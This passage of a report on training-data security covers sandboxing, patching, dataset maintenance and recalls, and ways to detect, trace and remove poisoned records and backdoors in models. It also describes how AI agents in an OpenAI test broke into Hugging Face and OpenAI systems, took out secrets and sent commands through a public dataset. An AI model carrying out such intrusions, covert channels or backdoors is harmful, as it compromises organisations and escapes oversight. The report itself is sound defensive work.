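A team cannot find every flaw or risky feature in advance, so it also has to limit what an attacker gains from one. The practitioner's post recommends a disposable worker for each job. The worker starts from a read-only system image, can open only the folders the job needs, and has no administrator rights over the cluster. It can make outbound connections only to addresses the job requires. When the job ends, the system destroys the worker and its temporary files.

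Each of these restrictions would have hindered the July intrusion at a different point. The table's assessments are judgements, since nobody has replayed the attack with the restrictions in place.

| Restriction | Likely effect on the July intrusion | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse outside references, and never evaluate templates from an upload | Closes both entry points | Undiscovered bugs in the software that decodes files |
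| Limit the worker to the files for its current job | Hides other datasets and internal files | A program can usually still read its own settings |
| Keep lasting credentials out of the worker | Leaves little of value in those settings | Attackers can still use the worker until the job ends |
| Block the cloud metadata service | Stops agents from acting as the machine itself | Credentials stored elsewhere |
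| Close outbound network access | Stops the worker from fetching the agents' control program | Anything that the service itself returns to the uploader |
| Destroy the worker after each job | Removes software that the agents installed | The same dataset can compromise the next worker |

Network restrictions can provide less protection than they seem to. The first secrets left Hugging Face through the dataset service's normal output, which no firewall would have blocked. The agents later sent commands through a public Hugging Face dataset, which their program on the workers checked every five seconds. Workers need access to the site to download datasets, so a list of permitted addresses would probably have allowed this traffic too.

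Refusing references and templates would have been more effective in this case, but a loader that strict would also reject the large datasets that some scientists legitimately split across several files. The HDF Group has asked developers which of these features they need, and will then decide what a profile for untrusted files should forbid. Until it does, a service can allow references only to other files in the same upload.

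There is some direct evidence that narrow permissions help. One agent obtained a worker's temporary credentials and could read information about that machine, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Hatagale adds that the cloud provider's permission rules rejected every real change the agents attempted through its interface. Hatagale's employer sells security testing, which may explain its enthusiasm for such controls, but OpenAI's account of the refused requests also supports them. Other agents succeeded with more powerful credentials, so restricting a worker's permissions helps little if a forgotten key gives access to everything else.

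The hypothetical team needs few computing resources to isolate incoming files. It can open each supplier's delivery in a separate worker and convert the records to plain text. A second program then checks the fields before the records enter the main store, since an attacker who controls the first worker also controls its output. If an attack came through Supplier 17's file, it could reach only the 50,000 records that supplier had sent. A public site with more than a million datasets would need considerably more resources to start a fresh worker for every file.

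### What fast patching achieves

Some of the most precisely dated evidence on patching comes from OpenAI's side of the same incident, though it concerns general computing software, not dataset loaders. OpenAI's test environment used Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing and distributing software packages. On 26 June, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. OpenAI discovered the extent of the breach on 5 July and took the affected system offline. By the next day, it had blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog.

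The company responded quickly once it understood the problem, but fixing one flaw in a program does little against an attacker who can find the next one within days. Testing resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were using a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same program. JFrog eventually fixed several more. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, reports that the release notes for one later version list eight flaws credited to OpenAI's staff.

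The attack on OpenAI's own machines on 19 July is a better example of why patching matters. Agents noticed that a machine was running a version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with a publicly known flaw (CVE-2026-53362). They downloaded a published exploit, adapted it and took full control of the machine. Installing a fixed kernel would have blocked this route. OpenAI describes the flaw as recent, so a team that installs updates once a month might well have been vulnerable too. A flaw belongs near the top of the ranking once a working exploit for it is public.

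The agents also attacked machine-learning infrastructure that was exposed to the internet. Their base outside OpenAI was a public service for testing AI models' hacking skills, which a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal. The service ran code that visitors submitted and did not require a login. Modal's own platform was not compromised, and patching would not have added the missing login. The team has to find mistakes like this by checking its settings and trying to reach its own services from outside.

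As with access controls, these cases cannot show how much an organisation lowers its overall risk by patching faster. The attacker was also unusual because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, and one of the models had been trained to be highly persistent.

Still, Hugging Face's timeline describes the individual weaknesses as familiar ones that a capable human could have found. They included unsafe dataset processing, overly broad access and credentials that lasted too long. The agents differed from a human mainly in how many things they tried. If each attempt has a one in 5,000 chance of finding a way in, a person who makes 100 attempts succeeds about 2% of the time, whereas 17,600 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The real odds were lower, since many of the recorded actions were not attempts to break in and the attempts were not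 independent. But the calculation suggests that teams have less reason than before to leave a weakness unfixed just because it seems tedious to exploit. Automating routine updates would help and give staff more time to check the features and settings that scanners miss.

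## Maintaining datasets after release

Developers usually respond to a software flaw by publishing a fixed version and a notice, but dataset publishers often do neither. Suppose the example team publishes its 2,000,000 records and finds Supplier 17's 250 poisoned ones six months later. By then, other organisations have copied the dataset, merged it with their own data and trained models on it. Deleting the poisoned records from the team's server would not remove them from those copies or change the trained models.

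A dataset's maintainers can handle defects much as software developers handle bugs, by accepting reports, ranking them, correcting the data and announcing the correction. Many defects are accidental, such as a wrong label, a password on a copied web page or a scientific paper that its journal has since retracted.

### A maintenance schedule

The table gives a possible schedule for the team. The intervals are judgements, and a dataset that changes daily would need shorter ones.

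| Task | Who does it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Re-check source addresses and hashes | Data engineer | Every month, and before anyone downloads the sources again |
| Scan for passwords and keys | Security engineer | Every delivery, and every update to the scanner |
| Remove duplicates | Data engineer | Every new version, after merging |
| Review reported records | Named maintainer, with someone who knows the subject | Any report; within a day for suspected poison, live passwords or illegal content |
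| Publish a new version with a change log | Engineer prepares it; two approvers release it | A confirmed serious defect; otherwise every three months |
| Warn users | Named maintainer | The day of the release, or earlier if users should stop training at once |
| Retire or delete old copies | Storage administrator, with two approvals | A corrected version replaces them, or the law requires deletion |

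Retiring a version means marking it as unsuitable for training but keeping it in restricted storage, because investigators may need it to work out which models were trained on the bad data. The team should delete illegal material and any personal data it has no right to keep.

In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners ask curators to download their sources again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed. Most of this work has to be automated, because many links in a large list will be dead. A program can mark the files at dead links as missing and send only changed files for screening.

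Maintainers should rank user reports by possible harm and by how many people have the affected version. A report of 250 suspected poisoned records should come before one of 5,000 misspelt place names.

Some publishers make specific promises. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), which introduces a mathematics benchmark, promises three years of maintenance, with a public change log and a label on every superseded version. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), which describes a collection of posts by AI agents, promises to acknowledge removal requests within 24 hours and act within 30 days. That may be reasonable for an old post, but it is far too long if the post contains a working password. *Dolma* (2024), which describes a three-trillion-token text collection, promises a change log but leaves users to keep track of versions themselves.

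Many dataset publishers make no commitment to maintain their data after release. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) found maintenance policies in about 54% of the papers it examined from the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and in only a few papers describing scientific datasets.

### Corrections that never reach the dataset

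Even when an official body corrects a text, the correction may not reach datasets that contain the text. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) examines this problem using the European Union's corrigenda, which are official corrections published separately from the original laws. EurlexResources, a dataset of EU legal acts, contained no corrigenda in the files that Gracia checked. Of the 2,082 errors that Gracia could test by searching, 1,989 (95.5%) were still in the dataset.

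In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a law. One correction to the French text of a directive raised the minimum period for keeping certain records from one year to two. The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain because an AI model did almost all the reading for the study, and Gracia changed the search rule after the original failed its first check. But a moderate error rate in the study would not change the conclusion.

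Gracia also found about 12,200 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train language models. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Of these papers' retraction notices, 7% cited falsified or fabricated data, and 22% cited a paper mill (a business that sells fake papers) or manipulated peer review. A maintainer could catch many retracted papers by comparing the collection with the public database of retractions every month.

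The effect of such errors on models is less clear. Gracia asked five language models 59 questions about serious errors that had been corrected. The models gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected version in 57% of answers, and gave the erroneous version in 45% of the rest. However, a model trained on the legal data preferred the erroneous passages no more than the model it was built from, so the study does not show that the wrong answers came from these datasets.

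When the models were given both passages without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than guessing. With dates and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose it 99% to 100% of the time. This supports attaching a correction notice to the affected record, although Gracia tested labels only in prompts, not in training data.

### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

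Withdrawing a dataset often fails to stop people from using it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined 946 papers that cited any of three datasets of faces or people, or datasets and models derived from them. Two of the three were MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces, and DukeMTMC, a set of surveillance-style videos. Their creators had withdrawn both in 2019 after criticism of how they had collected and used pictures of people.

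In a 20% sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. If the sample was typical, the totals were about 270 and 365. The real numbers were probably higher, because the researchers could not find every derivative and mostly did not study use outside published research.

The data was still easy to find after the datasets were taken down. MS-Celeb-1M was available from two archives, and two datasets containing DukeMTMC images were still available, although the original was gone. The creators also did not clearly tell people to stop using the data. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because the research challenge was over, which gave other researchers no reason to avoid it.

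There is little later evidence. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 found by Peng and his co-authors. The difference may be due as much to a different search as to a real decline, since the earlier figure counted repositories offering models trained on the dataset.

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2021) reported that the field had no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset. A simple improvement is to leave a notice where the download used to be. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) gives the example of Tiny Images, an image dataset withdrawn over offensive labels, whose page on Papers with Code carried a notice that it had been retracted and should not be used. Someone who downloads a renamed copy elsewhere still won't see such a notice.

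Peng and colleagues also cite Crawford and Paglen's argument against deleting everything, which is that researchers need access to the datasets behind systems that affect people's lives. Restricted storage can meet this need if users must state a purpose to gain access, except for material that is illegal to possess.

### The recall of LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024) reports more than 3,000 suspected instances. According to LAION (2024), the Stanford researcher had confirmed that 1,008 links were live. LAION withdrew the dataset and all the derivatives it could reach, and urged users to delete their copies or remove the suspect links.

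The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared more than eight months later, on 30 August 2024. Two child-protection organisations, one British and one Canadian, had supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses. LAION compared these, and hashes from Stanford, with hashes of its own images, so nobody had to open a suspect picture. LAION had computed its own hashes in early 2023 as a defence against swapped images, in response to poisoning research by Carlini and colleagues, and they turned out to be essential for removing illegal images.

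LAION describes the 2,236 links it removed through this matching as an upper bound on the number leading to abuse material. The bound holds only for material already on the partners' lists, because an unreported image would match no hash. LAION also removed about 65 million entries that an automatic filter rated very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords.

The larger removal also helps users clean existing copies. A list of only the illegal links would be dangerous to publish. Users can instead compare their old copy with the new release and delete every entry missing from it. Because the removed entries include tens of millions of other links, the comparison does not reveal which ones are illegal. The invented team could use this method for a defect it cannot safely describe in public, such as leaked medical records.

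The recall of LAION-5B did not change models already trained on it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* reports that the developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen disclosed training on parts of the dataset. Stanford's researchers recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that the company Runway had recently removed one such model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face.

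LAION complains that it learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, since LAION could have removed the links sooner if it had been told earlier. But LAION had not always treated reports as its responsibility. When someone found their own medical records through the dataset, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible. Removing the links would have kept the pictures out of later downloads, even though they would have stayed online.

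### Why datasets lack public advisories

A software advisory usually identifies the flaw, the affected versions and the fixed version. A CVE number lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Here is what a similar notice for the team's dataset might contain.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | DATA-2026-001 (invented) |
| Affected version | Training set version 3, with its signed Merkle root |
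| Defect | 250 records from Supplier 17 that may plant a backdoor |
| How to find them | Record numbers and hashes |
| Fixed version | Version 4 |
| Action | Stop training on version 3, remove the records from merged copies, and test models already trained on it |

The record numbers are necessary because a user who has reformatted the data can no longer match the hashes.

CVE entries rarely cover such defects. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) explains that the main catalogues were designed for fixed flaws in code. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* classed only about 1.57% of some 128,000 entries as relevant to AI, and about two-thirds of those were traditional software flaws. The rest, roughly 670 entries or 0.52% of the total, involved attacks on AI itself.

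NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for keeping most AI model problems out of the CVE system. A CVE should describe a specific weakness that users can fix, whereas any model may memorise data or respond badly to hostile inputs. NVIDIA would handle poisoned datasets through supply-chain security, but accepts that a deliberately backdoored model might deserve a CVE. This reasoning works well for general weaknesses of machine learning, but less well for 250 identified poisoned records in a particular dataset version, which are specific and fixable.

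Users often don't know which datasets they depend on. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) examined 2,406 datasets and found links to earlier or later datasets for only 68. Without such links, a scanner cannot detect whether a merged dataset contains a faulty one.

Recent attempts to improve reporting have mostly concerned models and applications. In October 2025, a working group presented the CVE Board with a draft guide on CVE numbers for AI products. The guide concentrated on problems such as unsafe model files and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a model's input), according to the board's minutes (CVE Board, 2025). AVID, a separate database of AI vulnerabilities, gives each entry an identifier and includes datasets in its categories. But *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only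 40 public vulnerability entries in AVID, all from 2022 and 2023.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and introduced a shared form. The existing forms had 7 to 53 fields, and someone who found a flaw in several companies' models often had to report it to each company separately. The new form has six required fields and can send one machine-readable report to many recipients. The researchers have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs, and they leave flaws that spread through shared training data to future work. Until a scheme for datasets exists, a publisher can at least number its own notices and post them beside the download. Requiring an email address for downloads, as many restricted datasets do, would also give the publisher a list of people to warn.

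### Live passwords in web data

Some defects need a repair outside the dataset. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials, scanned the December 2024 release of Common Crawl. The software searched 400 terabytes and tested each apparent password or key by trying to log in. It found 11,908 that worked, on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in 970.

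The title overstates the evidence, since the company did not examine DeepSeek's own training set. Developers filter Common Crawl heavily, which would have removed some of these pages. The scan still shows that a team using web data should expect to find working credentials in it.

Deleting a key from the dataset does not disable it or remove it from older copies, so the owner has to cancel it first. Truffle Security could not realistically contact nearly 12,000 website owners, many of whom would not have understood the problem, so it approached the companies that had issued the most keys. Together they cancelled or replaced several thousand. Leon argues that Common Crawl should not have to remove credentials, because its purpose is to archive the public web. Even if that is right, anyone preparing the archive for training can remove them.

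About 63% of the keys appeared on more than one page, and one appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. A model is much more likely to reproduce text that appears often in its training data.

### Removing duplicates

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured how strongly repetition affects leaks by generating large amounts of text with language models and searching it for exact passages from the training data. Passages that appeared ten times in the training data showed up in the generated text about 1,000 times as often, on average, as passages that appeared once. If leakage rose with the cube of the number of copies, as these figures suggest, cutting ten copies to five would reduce leakage by a factor of eight.

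The researchers then compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on C4, a large web dataset, and the other on a version of C4 without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples from each, the second model reproduced about one-twentieth as much training text as the first.

To use such a leak, an attacker also has to recognise which parts of a model's output are real training data. With a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 passages, the best method recognised up to 60% of heavily repeated passages but only 10% of those that appeared once. Deduplication considerably weakened two of the three recognition methods but had almost no effect on the best one. Its main benefit was therefore to reduce how much the model leaked.

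C4 shows that removing identical pages is not enough. Its creators had removed duplicates of whole training examples, but millions of passages still appeared ten times or more inside different documents. The stricter method, which removes repeated passages of at least 50 tokens, would also miss a short key on thousands of otherwise different pages, so a team needs a credential scanner as well.

The 20-fold reduction may not hold for current models, which are far larger than the ones tested. In the experiments, larger models reproduced more training text at every level of repetition. Doubling the number of training passes over the same data also produced about three times as many copied passages. Deduplicating a dataset therefore helps less if the developer trains on it many times.

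### Measuring drift

A dataset can also become outdated even if every record in it is correct. Data drift occurs when the data a deployed model receives starts to differ from the data it was trained on. For example, customers may start asking about a new product, or a supplier may switch from recording distances in miles to kilometres.

One common measure is the population stability index. The team divides records into groups and calculates

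PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of group *i* in the training data and *q*ᵢ is its share now. If three groups made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the training data and now make up 40%, 35% and 25%, the index is about 0.04. Practitioners often treat values below 0.1 as minor and values above 0.25 as large, though these are only rules of thumb. For a continuous quantity such as a distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

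Neither measure can detect whether the right answer for the same input has changed. To find out, the team has to label some recent records by hand and check the model's accuracy on them.

### Slow poisoning and unchanged accuracy

According to the joint guidance, gradual change is more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want quick, large effects. This rule makes sense for crude attacks, but the guidance's first example of drift, a switch from miles to kilometres, would cause an abrupt change.

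Attackers can also corrupt training data gradually. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied software that learns what normal network traffic looks like and regularly retrains on recent traffic. In what the paper called a boiling-frog attack, the attacker adds a little junk traffic and increases it step by step. Each retraining accepts the previous amount as normal, until the software no longer detects the traffic that the attacker wanted to hide.

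A monitor that compares each month only with the month before has the same weakness. Suppose a dataset has two groups, and an attacker raises one group's share of the records from 50% to 74% over a year, by two percentage points a month. The monthly index never exceeds about 0.002, but comparing the final data with the original gives 0.25. The team should therefore compare new data with a frozen, signed version as well as with last month's. This would reveal the slow change, but not whether an attacker caused it.

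Backdoors are harder for the rule to catch because they may cause no visible change. In experiments by Dahme and by Syros and colleagues, some poisoned models scored at least as well overall as clean ones. The data's distribution may hardly change either. If Supplier 17 had moved 250 of the team's 2,000,000 records from the 30% group to the 50% group, the index would be about 0.0000001.

Even if attacks tend to be more abrupt than drift, most abrupt changes may not be attacks. Suppose 1% of noticeable changes are attacks, and that 60% of attacks but only 20% of other changes are abrupt. Then only about 3% of abrupt changes are attacks, and a team that dismissed gradual changes as drift would miss 40% of attacks.

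The rule is most useful for deciding what to investigate first. The source of a change is often more informative than its speed. If a shift appears in all 40 suppliers' records at once, the team should check its own cleaning script and ask whether customers' behaviour has changed. If the shift appears only in Supplier 17's records, the team should stop using that supplier's new ones until it knows why.

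## Tracing poison and recovering from it

Suppose a customer tells the invented team that its classifier sorts every message containing a certain product code as an enquiry, even obvious complaints. This could be an ordinary mistake, the result of data drift, or Supplier 17's backdoor. If the team retrains on the same data, a backdoor will return. If it deletes suspicious files first, it may never find out who sent the poison or which other models were trained on it.

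### The order of work

The response has seven steps, and each relies on records that the team must have kept before the incident.

| Step | What the team does | What goes wrong without the records |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Saves the exact input, the answer and the model's version | Nobody can reproduce the error or trace it |
| Preserve | Takes the model out of service, stops automatic deletion, and copies the data, models and logs to separate storage | Routine clean-up destroys the evidence |
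| Find the records | Traces the bad answer to training records, and those to a supplier | If someone has overwritten the training set, the team searches data that the model never saw |
| List the models | Follows the provenance graph forward from the bad records | Affected models stay in use |
| Restore | Returns to a clean dataset version, or builds one | The only surviving version may contain the poison |
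| Retrain | Repeats the training with the saved code and settings | The team cannot tell whether a change comes from the data or the settings |
| Test | Tries the trigger on the old and new models | Without the old model, the team has nothing to compare |

The team should check for tampering before tracing the poison. If the records, labels or settings no longer match their signed hashes, someone changed them after approval, and comparing them with the approved copy will show where. If everything matches, as it would with Supplier 17's records, any poison was already in the approved version.

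### Scanning a finished model

Sometimes a team has no bad answer from the model to trace. It may only have heard that a supplier was hacked, or it may have downloaded a model without its training data. It then has to look for a backdoor in the model itself.

The largest test of this approach was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how research teams submitted detectors to the US standards institute NIST, which ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models.

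The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but worked less well as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for a small input change that reliably pushes the model towards one answer. It worked better on large models but takes much more computing.

TrojAI scored detectors mainly by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In 17 rounds, trigger-inversion detectors scored between 0.61 and 1.00. The best score was at least 0.91 in all but two rounds, one on street signs (0.86) and one on network traffic (0.71).

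Two detectors scored 1.00 in a round on language models. One of them, BAIT, relies on how a model poisoned to give a fixed response predicts each next word with near certainty once the response has begun. BAIT tries every token as the possible start of such a response and checks whether the model's predictions that follow have unusually high probability. A backdoor that writes different harmful code each time would probably be harder to find this way.

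The language models in that round were also easy cases, because NIST included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Researchers later took four detectors that had scored perfectly and tested them on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05, so they are not always much harder to detect. But an attacker may be satisfied with a backdoor that works one time in five if the model runs thousands of times a day.

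Detectors can also raise false alarms. A clean model can learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, which a detector may mistake for a backdoor. About half of the models in several of the test collections had backdoors, but backdoors are presumably much rarer in practice. If one downloaded model in 100 has a backdoor, a detector that catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean models will be right about only 8% of the models it flags. A flagged model therefore needs further investigation before anyone concludes that it has a backdoor.

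### Tracing one bad answer to its records

Once the team has found a bad answer, it can search the training data for the cause. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) does this by repeatedly discarding records that the bad answer did not depend on.

1. For each training record, calculate how the model's final layer would have to change to treat that record as something it had never learned.
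2. Divide the records into two clusters according to these changes. Poisoned records tend to fall together because they all taught the model the same thing.
3. For each cluster, fine-tune a copy of the model to forget that cluster while keeping everything else.
4. Give the copy the input that caused the bad answer. If the copy is at least as confident in the bad answer as the original model was, discard the cluster as innocent.
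5. Divide the remaining records again, and continue until no cluster can be discarded. The records left over are the suspected poison.

In symbols, the method discards a cluster if

ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*) ≥ ℓ(*F*⁻(*x*), *y*),

where *x* is the input, *y* is the bad answer, *F* is the original model and *F*⁻ is the copy that has forgotten the cluster. The loss ℓ is low when a model is confident in *y*. In one test on small photographs, the loss was 0.09 for the original model, 0.02 after it forgot an innocent cluster and 6.91 after it forgot a poisoned one, so the two cases were easy to tell apart.

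The researchers tested six attacks on datasets of 762 to 2.6 million records. Three attacks used false labels, and three used correct labels with subtly altered inputs. For each of nine combinations of attack and dataset, they traced 1,000 bad answers. Precision (the share of flagged records that were poisoned) was at least 98.4%, and recall (the share of poisoned records that were flagged) was at least 96.8%. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. An older technique, influence functions, reached less than 69% on both measures in one test and did not finish a larger test in 15 days.

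At the lowest rates, the invented team would find 242 of its 250 poisoned records and wrongly flag about four others. It should not expect to do so well, because the attacks with false labels used 10% poison, 800 times the share in the team's data. But because every row includes a supplier's number, the team could still identify the source of the poison with a much worse result. Suppose the method found only 125 of the poisoned records and wrongly flagged 2,000 good ones, spread evenly across the suppliers. Supplier 17 would have about 175 flagged records, compared with about 50 for every other supplier.

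Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method and could read all the training data. These attackers made their poison resemble good records, added records to fill the gap between the two, split the poison into separate groups or combined two triggers. Most of these tricks weakened the attack more than the trace. Against a face-recognition model, adding 10,000 records reduced the attack's success from 99.8% to 21%, while the trace's precision fell only to 94.1%. That loss of precision is nearly six percentage points, although the paper's overview gives the largest loss as under four.

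The method can also help decide whether a bad answer comes from poisoning. If neither cluster can be discarded in the first round, the method classes the answer as an ordinary error or as an attack that needed no poisoned data. It raised no false alarms in about 2,500 such cases.

Tracing poison this way requires the complete training data. If Supplier 17's file is missing, the trace cannot find the poison and may wrongly class the bad answer as an ordinary error. An attacker might also craft an input that leads the trace to an innocent supplier. Shan and colleagues did not test this attack, but they advise having a person confirm the result and checking it against reliable provenance records before blaming anyone.

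### Poison from several suppliers

Making a model forget one source at a time works badly when several sources supplied the same poison, because the remaining copies keep the backdoor working and no single source appears responsible. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by not removing anything. It is designed for organisations that train a model together without sharing their records, so it identifies the owners of bad data rather than individual records.

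During training, the system saves a compressed gradient for every record at several checkpoints. When a bad answer appears, it computes the gradient for that input and measures how closely each saved gradient points in the same direction. An owner's score is the average of its *k* closest matches:

*s* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ) / *k*,

where *c*₁ to *c*ₖ are the highest similarity scores among that owner's records. A value of 32 for *k* worked well in several tests. Averaging over all 50,000 of Supplier 17's records would dilute the signal from the 250 bad ones. Copies of a record held by other owners do not affect its score.

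The table shows what share of the guilty owners each method identified among ten owners, with thresholds meant to accuse only 0.1% of innocent owners. The rival method makes the model forget each owner's data in turn.

| Attack on small photographs | One guilty owner: forgetting | One guilty owner: UTrace | Four guilty owners: forgetting | Four guilty owners: UTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger, false labels | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 95.5% |
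| Visible trigger, many random labels | 22.1% | 99.5% | 0% | 95.3% |
| False labels for one group of pictures | 92.1% | 72.2% | 1.6% | 24.0% |
| Altered pictures, correct labels, one target | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered pictures, correct labels, hidden trigger | 79.4% | 35.3% | 9.4% | 0.2% |

With the plain visible trigger, forgetting found slightly more of the guilty owners, but when there was one guilty owner it also wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the innocent ones, compared with 0.02% for UTrace. UTrace does much better when the trigger comes with many random labels, an attack the researchers designed to defeat forgetting. Neither method is much use when four owners share an attack that keeps the labels correct. UTrace still tended to rank guilty owners near the top in those cases, which could guide an investigation even without a firm accusation. The table does not include the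 clustering method from *Poison Forensics*, but Rose and colleagues argue that it uses a similarly unreliable way of forgetting.

UTrace doesn't need the original records during the trace, which helps if a supplier has since had to delete them. However, the team has to save the gradients during training, before it knows anything is wrong.

There is much less evidence on tracing poison in large language models. In the closest test, on a model that classified film reviews, UTrace identified 81.3% of guilty owners when the trigger was a style of writing, compared with 4.7% for the forgetting method. The computation required is a serious obstacle for models that write text. Even a lighter version of the method has to run the model over every training document at each checkpoint. Each checkpoint takes roughly a third of the computation of training on the same text, so three would take about as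 much as another training run.

### Rolling back data and models

Once the team suspects Supplier 17, it follows the provenance graph to training set version 3, the classifier and any model fine-tuned from it. It should also look for models trained on the classifier's outputs. If another department used the classifier to label its own data, the wrong labels may have carried the backdoor into that department's model.

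Supplier 17's first delivery was already poisoned, so the team has no earlier version that contains clean records from that supplier. It has to build version 4 by deleting either the flagged records or all 50,000 from the supplier. Deleting all 50,000 is safer, because a trace covers only the poison behind one bad answer and could miss a second backdoor from the same supplier.

Partial deletion can even be part of an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues describe an attacker who adds records that have little effect on the model at first, then asks for some of them to be removed. Retraining on the rest activates the poison. A supplier who asks to withdraw a few hundred particular records may have an honest reason, but the team should retest the model after removing them.

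If the poison entered at a late stage of training, such as fine-tuning, developers can also roll back to the model saved before that stage and repeat the training from there. This seldom works for pretraining, because developers usually shuffle the documents, which spreads the poison throughout the run. Any checkpoint good enough to be useful has probably already learned from some of it.

### The cost of full retraining

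Retraining from scratch without the bad records is the most reliable repair. The hypothetical team would retrain on 1,950,000 records, which is probably affordable for a classifier.

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. The largest model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, would need about 2 × 10²² operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training that model would take about 14,000 chip-hours and cost $28,000. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about 25 million chip-hours and cost $50 million. A developer who retrained a model from scratch would also have to repeat all the later training and might have no replacement for months.

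Retraining works only if the team removes enough of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of a training set. Identifying 80% of the manipulated records and retraining without them was not enough to remove the harmful effects. For the invented team, the equivalent would be finding 200 of the 250 records, which is another reason to delete everything from the suspect supplier.

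### Unlearning without retraining

Approximate unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several practical methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. According to a summary in *The Unseen Threat* (2026), they trained models on clean and poisoned data, then applied leading unlearning algorithms to the poisoned part, but the backdoor remained. A model retrained only on clean data did not have it. In the version published in 2025, Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining.

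More encouragingly, in the *Corrective Machine Unlearning* experiments, Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated records. The algorithm weakens the parameters that matter most to the known bad records. It can therefore weaken the whole backdoor, whereas a retrained model learns it again from the records that nobody found. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduced an improved version that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

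These findings are compatible, because the success of unlearning seems to depend heavily on the attack. *MUBox* (2025), which compares unlearning methods, found that their success varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack, even though the researchers assumed that the model's owner had already identified the poison. When they raised the number of false labels from 2,500 to 5,000, one method no longer preserved the model's normal accuracy. *Hard to Forget* (2021) found that an attacker can also design poison to make some unlearning methods slow and expensive.

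TrojAI also tested repairs, including ones for which the defender doesn't know the trigger. It scored them by

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal performance kept).

The best entry for language models scored only 0.52, and the trigger still worked on its repaired models about 66% of the time on average. Even the 0.52 overstates its success, because the average included clean models, which automatically received full marks for the first factor. On images, one team reached 0.97 with software that corrected the model's internal signals while it ran. The software had to learn from a collection of known backdoored models and needed 300 reference pictures. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model remains an unsolved problem.

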